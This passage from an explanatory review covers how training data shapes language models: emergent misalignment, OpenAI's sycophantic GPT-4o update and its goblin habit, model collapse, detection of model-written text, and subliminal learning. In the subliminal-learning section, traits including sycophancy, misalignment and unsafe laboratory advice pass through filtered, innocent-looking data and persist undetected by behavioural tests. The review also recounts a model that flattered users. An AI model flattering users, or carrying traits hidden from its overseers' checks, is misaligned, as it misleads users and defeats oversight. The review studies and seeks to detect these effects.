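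It is also unclear which training data gave rise to these features. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and many of these were about villains, domination and manipulation. They used web documents as a substitute because the models' training data is not public. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

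Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably reproduce emergent misalignment, even after Vetter and colleagues reformatted them as answers to prompts. At most 4.6% of responses were misaligned, and many were incoherent. When Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote using the documents as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent responses. The rate reached 4.0% under the same settings when the inspiration came from random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but the experiments don't establish whether the rest came from the form of the answers or from something specific to model-written text.

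Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could easily reproduce it. They could also compare the model before and after a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, which probably made the relevant changes easier to spot.

### Two diagnoses from OpenAI

Failures in deployed models can be harder to diagnose because developers often change several things at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

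OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests before release had not specifically measured sycophancy. Standard evaluations and a small user trial gave good results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

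Going back to the earlier version restored more balanced answers, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused the problem. But the rollback reversed all the changes at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. OpenAI could have tested its explanation by retraining the model without individual changes or combinations of them. It reported no such experiment and described its explanation as an "early assessment".

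OpenAI had better evidence about what caused a stranger, mostly harmless problem. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. This linked the mentions to the personality but did not establish that its training caused them, because the personality's prompt also asked for playful language.

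OpenAI then compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these mentions in 76.2% of the datasets. This was the most direct evidence about the habit's origin in training, because it measured what the training had rewarded while keeping the task the same. As mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the personality.

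OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but did not report retraining the same model with only the reward removed. Without that comparison, we can't measure how much of the habit the reward caused. Some of the habit may have come from model-written text, because the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

Neither report describes any analysis of activations. For the goblins, OpenAI relied on usage data, reward scores and training data, most of which outside investigators cannot normally see.

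## How repeated training on model outputs degrades a model

Training on model outputs may pass on a habit, as with OpenAI's goblins, but repeating this training over generations of models can also make content disappear. Suppose only a few web pages give the right date for the Treaty of Halvern. A model trained on them might never mention that date in its own writing, and a successor trained only on that writing could not learn it.

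*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. Early on, a model loses information about rare content. Later, its outputs have little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Errors can build up because a network can't represent the data exactly, because training doesn't find the best fit, or because each training sample is finite, which is enough by itself to cause collapse.

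### Shrinking variety and vanishing events

Take a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and draw 100 numbers from it. Fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The fitted variance measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. On average it therefore comes out at 99/100 of the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After 50 generations,

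expected variance = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 61% of the original. Most runs do worse, because a few with large variances pull the average up. The median run keeps only a little over a third.

Multiplying each fitted variance by 100/99 corrects the bias. The expected variance then stays at 1 in every generation, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the actual variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage falls and rises don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

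Rare events can vanish much faster. Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training sample exactly, and an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that it is absent from a sample of 1,000 is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it can't return as long as each model trains only on the previous model's outputs. If it appears, it has a similar risk of being lost in the next generation. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

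Larger samples greatly slow both processes. With 10,000 samples per generation, the Gaussian is expected to keep 99.5% of its variance after 50 generations, and the rare event has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being absent from the first sample.

A language model generalises beyond the frequencies in its training data, so it can give some probability to sentences that never appeared there. That may preserve a rare grammatical construction, but it won't recover an arbitrary fact, such as a treaty being signed in 1742, because the date can't be inferred from those of other treaties.

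### The first language model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each one for another 64, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment in which each generation of a language model was trained on text produced by the previous one. With none of the original data kept, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. Given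 a prompt about church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finite samples, because the models generated text with beam search, which here kept only the five most probable partial continuations at each step. Beam search would remove unlikely text even if every model fitted its data perfectly. But repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the damage. When the researchers penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment.

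The effect of repeatedly training a model on model outputs depends heavily on what happens to the human-written data. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models*, an early popular account, reported that even small quantities of model text eventually become "poisonous", but later work suggests that conclusion is too general.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) distinguish three ways to update a training set. Developers can replace the old data with new model outputs, add the outputs to the old data, or combine the two and train on a fixed-size sample. They consider the third the most realistic because developers reuse old data but have limited computing power.

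A model that estimates a single average shows why accumulation helps. Let e be the expected squared error from averaging one generation's samples. With replacement, every generation adds a new error of that size. With accumulation, the newest samples are only 1/t of the data at generation t, so they move the estimate by 1/t of their own error and add e/t² to the expected squared error:

replacement: e + e + e + … = t × e

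accumulation: e + e/4 + e/9 + … < (π²/6) × e ≈ 1.64e

The error grows without limit in one case and stays below 1.65 times its initial size in the other. Vu and colleagues cite work that extends this bound to a much wider class of models.

Accumulation alone can't reduce the error below its starting level, because no new information arrives. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved what happens when it does. In their setting, each generation adds fresh real data and outputs from the latest model to everything collected before. Let α be the share of real data in each addition. Let p describe how quickly the learning method improves on real data alone, so that its error on n samples is at most a constant times n⁻ᵖ. After t generations the error is at most a constant times

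t^(−min(p, α))

with an extra factor of log t if p and α are equal.

The share α limits how fast the error can fall because the model learns partly from its predecessors' errors. Suppose those errors fell as t^(−α). Their average over all generations so far would be about t^(−α)/(1 − α). Multiplying this average by 1 − α, the share of the data that comes from models, gives about t^(−α) again, so the inherited error falls no faster than that.

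If p is 0.5 and more than half of each addition is real, running four times as many generations halves the upper bound on the error. If only a tenth is real, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many generations. A small share of real data is therefore enough for the model to recover eventually, but recovery may be very slow.

The proof assumes that the learning method achieves its rate on every distribution in a class that also contains mixtures of its members. It also requires a measure of error under which the distance to a mixture is no greater than the weighted average of the distances to its parts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood and cross-entropy, the usual training objectives for language models, don't directly satisfy these assumptions. The real data must also be unbiased, because if their source has a constant bias, the models converge on that bias. For example,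 if human authors keep misdating the treaty to 1724, training on more of their pages won't correct the error.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters 50 times in a row. When they used only generated text, the variety of its outputs fell almost to zero. With 10% fresh real text in each round, the outputs stayed varied and perplexity on real text kept improving. They didn't measure whether the model retained individual rare facts.

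Other authors are less optimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) states that adding small, fixed proportions of real data is not enough to stop it. Different setups probably explain some of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues keep all earlier data and add new real samples. They cite earlier work in which reintroducing a little of the original data only delayed collapse.

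Text from a different model can even supply missing knowledge. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on mathematics problems, then updated both for 15 generations on equal parts of original data and text that the two models had generated. The mathematics model's loss (its average prediction error) on science questions fell from 3.7 to 3.0, while its loss on mathematics barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3. When the updates used only generated text, its loss on mathematics rose to 1.9. The drawback of sharing text was that the two models' outputs became more alike.

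### A collapse caused by a random seed

Theory usually predicts gradual decline, but some experiments have found severe repetition within a few generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one kind of rapid collapse to the program that generates the text. Such programs choose tokens by combining a model's probabilities with random numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. In vLLM, a common program for running language models, if a batch of prompts is given one seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers at any given step. The program then tends to choose the same tokens in unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the tokens more probable, and reusing the seed in the next generation favours them again.

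Over three generations, the share of distinct four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's outputs fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When Liu and Han changed one line of code to give each generation a new seed, the share ended at 0.95. When they gave each prompt its own seed, the share stayed above 0.99, even if they reused the same seeds every generation. The prompts and the training recipe were the same throughout. Separate seeds also prevented the rapid drop in six other models.

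To see how much of the damage was in the weights, Liu and Han used separate seeds to sample from the third-generation model of the reused-seed run. The share of distinct sequences recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had filled every earlier sample still appeared in 46% of the new ones. The problem had started in the sampler, but by the third generation, training had encoded part of it in the weights.

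Without the reused seed, five of the eight models Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, as theory predicts. The other three became incoherent, which the diversity score didn't show. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long strings of symbols in 93% of its samples, but because the strings differed, the score stayed near 1. Liu and Han ran most of these experiments only once per setting. They also found signs of a shared seed in the released data of a published study of model collapse, but didn't test how much it had affected that study's results.

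### Other ways to lose rare content

A model whose answers vary little and leave out rare facts may never have trained on another model's text. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are, can produce the same symptoms without changing the weights. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model gives two possible words probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 98.8% and 1.2%.

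Data filters can delete the few pages that mention an obscure treaty. Preference training, which rewards the answers that people rate highly, can concentrate a model's outputs on a familiar style. Small networks may not retain rare facts even when their training data includes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small models trained on a larger model's outputs often fail on rare knowledge. Those failures could come from the network's size, the source of its data, or both.

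The symptom therefore can't identify contamination, but comparisons that change one thing at a time can separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Sample from the same weights at temperature 1 | The variety returns |
| Preference training | Test a copy saved just before that stage | The earlier copy has the variety |
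| Data filtering | Train the same network on the unfiltered data | The new network has the rare facts |
| Small network | Train a larger network on the same data | The larger network has them |
| Training on model outputs | Train the same network on matched human text | The new network keeps what the other lost |

Outside investigators can sometimes make the first comparison, but the others usually require the developer's saved models or training data. Several causes may also act together. For example, a filter might remove human-written pages that give the correct date, 1742, and let through fluent model-written pages that give 1724. Both the filter and the earlier model would then have contributed to the loss of the correct date.

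### Looking for a signature of collapse

An internal signature would be useful if it appeared after training on model outputs and not after these other changes. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how activations change over five generations. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B repeatedly on their own text, and trained matched copies for just as long on fresh real text. By the fifth generation, the Pythia model trained on its own text had 2.13 times the perplexity of its matched copy, and the Gemma model had 1.46 times.

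A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model reconstructed the activations of these models less and less accurately, compared with those of the matched copies. In Gemma, the effect was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Further training of the autoencoder removed most of the difference. In Pythia, the autoencoder's best individual features remained worse at identifying the subject matter, although all the features together did about as well as before. Similarly, if a map's axes are turned from north and east to two diagonals, the map still gives every location, but finding how far north a place lies takes two numbers instead of one. Gemma showed no consistent effect of this kind.

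The matched copies rule out continued training as the explanation. But filtering or preference training might also shift activations enough that an old autoencoder fits them badly, and Gupte and colleagues didn't compare their results with either. They also trained each sequence of models only once.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, proposed a measure that needs only a model's outputs. A separate, fixed network maps each response to a point in a 384-dimensional space, and the measure estimates how much of that space the responses fill. After 50 generations, the typical spread per dimension had fallen to about 67% of its initial value when each new model started from the original weights, and to about 2% when each started from its predecessor's weights. A more conservative version of the measure hardly changed in the second case. Gu and colleagues kept the sampling settings fixed,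 so temperature doesn't explain the decline, but lowering the temperature of a healthy model would presumably reduce the spread too.

Two other proposed signs have the same weakness. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a model's uncertainty about its next output shrinks well before standard test scores get worse. This could be a useful early warning, but preference training can also concentrate a model's predictions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that image generators shift from producing new images to reproducing their training images, and that this shift is closely related to how varied the training set is. Heavy filtering can also make a training set less varied. So far, no internal signature appears to have passed a test against all the rival causes.

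### Detecting model text in a training set

Developers could instead look for model-written text before training on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a collection of documents without knowing which model might have written them. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly the frequencies of rare phrases fall off, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance of these measurements from those of clean text,

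score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where f contains the three measurements, μ their averages in clean text, and Σ their usual variation and correlation.

In tests with four text generators, the method ranked a generated document above a clean one 81–97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The range was 82–96% when the panel left out any model related to the generator. Each test used only 12 generated and 12 clean documents. In 36 small collections that mixed clean sentences with repetitive templates, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of templates, but vocabulary alone had a higher one, 0.97.

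The rate of false alarms depended on how the researchers set the threshold. A threshold based on 15 clean documents flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic texts, although the target was 5%. With 100 further documents for calibration, the rate was between 4% and 7% in all six domains, but most of these texts also came from templates. Myakala and colleagues did not test text from models repeatedly trained on model outputs, so their results concern model-written text in general.

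Removing suspicious text from training data can cause the loss of facts it is meant to prevent. Myakala and colleagues mixed statements of eight invented facts with generated text, removed the most suspicious parts, and trained a model on the rest. Removing 75% of the mixture deleted three of the facts, and the model's recall fell from 88% to 63%.

Better detectors will also meet a mathematical limit as model text becomes more like human text. Let d be the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of texts. A detector amounts to a set of texts that it flags, so for any detector

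share of model texts flagged − share of human texts flagged ≤ d

If d is 0.1 and a detector flags 5% of human texts, it can flag at most 15% of model texts. When d is zero, no detector can do better than guessing. Developers can avoid this limit only with additional information, such as a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to its outputs) or records of who wrote a text.

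Large collections are easier to judge than single documents because small differences add up. For n independent documents that are either all human-written or all model-written, the best detector's two error rates (false alarms and misses) add up to at most

(1 − d²)^(n/2)

With d = 0.1, 1,000 documents bring this sum below 1%. If a suspect collection is only 10% model-written, its distance from purely human text falls to 0.01, and the same guarantee requires 100,000 documents. These figures assume a detector built with exact knowledge of both distributions, which no real detector has. Even that detector might show that a training set contains model-written text, but not whether a person or a model wrote the page that dates the Treaty of Halvern to 1724.

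## How traits pass through data that looks unrelated

OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data because the word appeared there. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They told a language model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists. The copy became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Researchers call the model with the trait the teacher and the copy the student.

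### The number-list experiments

The teacher usually gets its trait from a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. Researchers then ask it, for example, to continue "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators, and the student trains on the rest without the system prompt.

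*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original experiments removed 23–38% of the responses, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the openly available Qwen2.5-7B it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues used such solutions to pass on misalignment.

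Several controls suggest that the lists contain no readable reference to the trait. Cloud and colleagues asked AI judges to find it in the data, and they put hundreds or thousands of lists into a model's prompt instead of training it on them. Neither approach identified the animal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers within each list destroyed the effect. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so those frequencies can't be the whole signal. Transfer also mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which would be unlikely if the lists contained a general hint about owls.

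### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which shifts the weights in the direction that most reduces a loss. Here a lower loss means more of the trait. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. If the steps are small enough, the student's step can't increase the student's value of that same loss, and it reduces it unless the two steps are at right angles.

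Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a short derivation for students that minimise squared error. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J record how strongly each output responds to each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so

student's step ∝ JᵀJΔ

overlap with the teacher's step ∝ ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

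The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for these inputs.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its love of owls is 3w₁ + w₂, and the number it writes is w₁ − 2w₂. Changing the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1) raises its love of owls by 1.0 and its number by 0.1. A student that starts from the same weights can match the new number by changing its own weights by (0.02, −0.04). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but its love of owls still rises by 0.02. If the student had started from different weights, the gap between its number and the teacher's would mostly reflect their different starting points, and closing that gap could just as easily lower the student's love of owls.

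The theorem covers only one step and doesn't determine how much of the trait transfers. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues devised a small experiment with a network that reads handwritten digits and has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it then recognised digits well above chance. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the steps in this experiment stayed weakly aligned throughout training and that this alignment helped cause the result.

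Another gap between the theorem and the owl experiment is that a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so Δ is zero and the theorem doesn't directly apply. Explaining the owl results requires some account of how a prompt can act like a change in the model.

### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens and steering vectors

A language model's activations have far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens, so the directions that favour different tokens have to overlap. In 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that this overlap, which they called token entanglement, explains subliminal learning. If the directions for "owl" and "087" overlap, telling the teacher to love owls makes it more likely to output "087", and training the student on "087" makes it more likely to output "owl".

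Simon Schrodi and colleagues then removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the trait still transferred. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different next tokens. Training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the signal is by comparing each token's probability under biased and neutral prompts. In a typical list from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference.

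This is roughly as expected, because a token that every teacher would choose gives the student little information about which teacher wrote it. Identifying divergence tokens locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how training on digits produces a preference for owls.

Entanglement can still matter in some experiments, despite the rebuttal. Madl had students imitate a teacher that favoured a particular name, while excluding that name from the training loss. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. When Madl changed the name's output direction so that it no longer overlapped with its neighbours, the effect almost disappeared, while a random change of the same size left it intact. Traits may therefore pass through different parts of the network in different experiments.

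*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how the student learns the trait. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that a system prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations. Adding this shift to an unprompted model's activations made it write lists that passed on the preference. Removing the shift from a prompted teacher almost eliminated the transfer.

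In this account, a vector that gives a model a preference for cats also affects the numbers the model writes. A student trained only on those numbers can reproduce the effects by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference. Blank and colleagues found such a vector in the students. Returning the activations along that direction to their values in the original model reduced the trait's expression by more than half. Across 16 animals, preferences that a vector could induce directly were more likely to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. The account would explain why transfer between different models usually fails, since the same preference affects the numbers differently in each model.

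### Noise in the weights

A model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe call a signal semantic if it comes from associations like this, learned from training data. They argue that traits pass mostly through non-semantic signals, which come from accidental connections between weights.

To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should obscure learned associations but create more accidental ones. With the noise, the change in preference after training was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds.

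The result counts against the idea that fragile learned associations carry the signal. It doesn't show that accidental connections carry it in the original models, because noise might make the teacher's numbers more sensitive to its system prompt, or make the student's preferences easier to change with any kind of training. The noisy models had nearly the same preferences as the originals before training, but that doesn't rule out either possibility.

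Researchers could give teacher and student different noise, which should weaken the transfer if the signal depends on accidental features the two models share. They could also train noisy students on text that openly praises owls. If those students also changed 1.9 times as much, noise would simply have made the model easier to influence. Hadley and Gultepe say they didn't try giving the two models different noise, and they accept that their experiment shows sensitivity to noise but doesn't prove that noise is the cause.

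### Transfer to related traits

Hadley and Gultepe argue that if the connections are accidental, a teacher that loves tigers and one that loves lions need not write similar lists. However, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer depends on how related the traits are. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, then measured how much each student's probability for all 30 answers had risen. In all 30 combinations of model, subject and data type, transfer was stronger between related traits than between unrelated ones. In 12 settings with Qwen2.5-7B, teachers that changed the probabilities of numbers or other tokens in similar ways also tended to have similar effects on students, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72.

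These findings are compatible with a weaker form of the non-semantic argument, in which the link between traits and numbers is arbitrary but similar traits still produce similar numbers. There may be no reason in human culture why a love of emerald should favour one number over another. But if the activations for emerald and green are close together, the same accidental connections will turn them into similar lists of numbers.

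In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), the student's preference for some other answer, often a related one, grew more than its preference for the teacher's trait. The teacher's trait gained most in the other 25% or so, compared with the 3% expected if all 30 answers had been equally likely to. One teacher loved vermilion, but its student's probability of answering "red" rose more than 50,000-fold compared with a control student, while its probability of answering "vermilion" rose only about 1.2-fold. An investigator who noticed this student's preference for red might look for a teacher that preferred red and never suspect the right one.

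### Steered and prompted teachers

Hadley and Gultepe's most useful diagnostic result concerns how the teacher acquired its trait. They used a system prompt to give some teachers the trait and a steering vector for others. They computed the vector by taking the model's activations on a request to talk about one animal and subtracting the average over 55 animals. Both kinds of teacher passed their preferences on to students. The researchers then measured what fine-tuning had added to each student's activations.

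Students of steered teachers had a recognisable copy of the steering vector, strongest at the layer where the researchers had applied the original. The tokens most associated with the copy included "Cats" and "CAT". Students of prompted teachers showed the same behaviour without the copy, and most of their associated tokens were unrelated to the animal. When Hadley and Gultepe froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector, the vector picked up the preference from steered data but not from prompted data.

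This conflicts with Blank and colleagues, who found a shared vector in prompted teachers and their students. The disagreement may come partly from what each team compared the student with. Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector for talking about the animal. A student could resemble the first and not the second. But that doesn't explain why training a vector directly on prompted data failed. The two teams also used different models, and neither result settles what happens in general.

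Hadley and Gultepe also looked for the trait before any training, by running the unmodified model on the lists. Its activations on steered data were not detectably related to the teacher's vector, but its gradients were, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. Activations reflect how the model processes the numbers it reads, while these gradients show how its activations would have to change to make those numbers more likely. Someone who only reads activations could miss a signal that training will amplify. For prompted data, neither measurement revealed the animal. Even for steered data, the researchers needed to know the candidate vectors in advance.

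### Whether noise rules out a short explanation

Hadley and Gultepe suggest that if the relevant structure in the weights is noise, it may have no explanation much shorter than a full description of it. They are probably right about some questions, such as why a model that loves owls favours 087 over 088. The answer may depend on thousands of small accidents and have no summary much shorter than a list of them.

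Someone investigating the student's preference for owls doesn't usually need to answer that question. The internal cause may be a single added vector, as Blank and colleagues found. The preference came from training on lists from a copy of the student that preferred owls, which researchers can test by training another student on lists from a neutral copy. If the weights are available, researchers can also describe the choice of numbers briefly, as the numbers that become more likely when the owl vector is added.

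The argument would be stronger if the change in the student were also spread through the network without a pattern, as it seemed to be for Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students. But comparing models before and after training can reveal the trait even when the route from teacher to student is arbitrary. The earlier study of readable traces from narrow fine-tuning included a model that had learned to prefer cats from number lists. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits without the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions for words in the original model.

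### Finding a trait without knowing what to look for

In practice, an investigator may not know which trait to test for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing several students of one teacher. Each student starts from the same model and trains on the teacher's outputs for a different task. The researchers assume that the trait changes every student's weights by a similar amount, while useful skills vary from task to task.

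Their method takes the average change in weights and divides it, direction by direction, by how much the students differ:

estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in weights)

where S records the variation between students. Suppose three students move by 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 along the trait direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The average change is mostly skill, 6 compared with 1. But the variances are 0.005 for the trait and about 10.7 for the skill, so after division the trait scores 200 and the skill about 0.56.

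Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true trait direction under three assumptions. The trait must transfer more consistently than any shared skill, its strength must not rise or fall with those skills, and changes specific to single tasks must roughly cancel out. If inconsistency is a direction's variance divided by its squared average, then

share of the estimate that misses the trait ≤ (trait's inconsistency / skills' inconsistency)² + a small error

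The proof also requires at least two more students than independent shared skills, so with nine students, there can be at most seven such skills.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using animal preferences as the traits and ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals and first names, code, and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the trait direction from the other nine and removed it from the student's weights. At a suitable strength, the removal eliminated the preference and preserved performance on the tasks they measured. Pushing the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An investigator could notice this without having thought to look for animals.

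The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to examine what the direction does. It also requires several datasets from the suspected teacher. All ten tasks used the same system prompt for a given animal, which probably made the trait unusually consistent. A trait that appears only in certain circumstances would be a harder test, and Egan and colleagues leave that for future work.

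### A threshold for sycophancy

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples. It compares the student's task to inferring a faint cause from noisy effects. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) reported that far fewer examples can be enough. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 to be sycophantic and another to correct users' mistakes. They then trained copies of the second model on between 100 and 8,000 number lists from the first. With about 250 lists, the copies gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time, and more lists made little difference.

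Vir and Bhatnagar call this a sharp transition, but they tested no amounts between 100 and 250. They also scored answers with a small model that measures how similar sentences are, which is a crude way to detect sycophancy. Another difficulty is that the students had just learned to correct users, and training on any numbers might undo some of that. On five other measures, control students trained on the original GPT-2's numbers drifted back towards the original model. Comparing the two groups of students would therefore give better evidence of a threshold than measuring how far students moved from where they started.

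In the same study, the weight changes in corrupted students and controls were similar in size and in which layers changed most, but their directions differed considerably. Both groups ended about 40 to 45 units from the starting weights and about 35 units from each other, which implies an angle of roughly 50 degrees if the two changes were equal in length. The study nonetheless reports that the changes looked almost identical and so would be hard to detect.

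### Beyond small models and number lists

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models of at most about eight billion parameters with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, weaker at higher ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models. These results make it doubtful that transfer happens in pretraining, which also changes every weight. Results can differ even with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe found that the same model's preference for the target animal rose to almost 100%.

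Whether a trait shows up also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but a trait that stops appearing in answers may still be in the network.

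Vo and colleagues found evidence of this in chains of ten students, where each student started as a fresh copy of the same model and trained on its predecessor's number lists. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the teachers' preference. Adding the tenth students' shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. The same test with a control chain produced no mentions of owls.

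This is recursive contamination that a behavioural test could miss completely. However, Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because their teachers wrote many usable lists, so the rates can't be taken as typical. Each student also trained on the output of only one predecessor, so it is unknown whether a trait would survive in a mixture of text from many sources, as on the web.

Other experiments suggest that the effect isn't limited to fine-tuning on numbers. Kim and Choi (2026) report in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a trait can pass from an AI judge to a student that never sees the judge's text. The student writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Vo and colleagues cite work in which a trait passed between different types of model through ordinary language, but not through numbers.

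In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model trained to give unsafe laboratory advice wrote answers about safety, and an AI filter kept only those it judged safe. A student model trained on the remaining answers gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Because the data and the trait concern the same subject, some of the effect could come from subtly bad advice that the filter missed.

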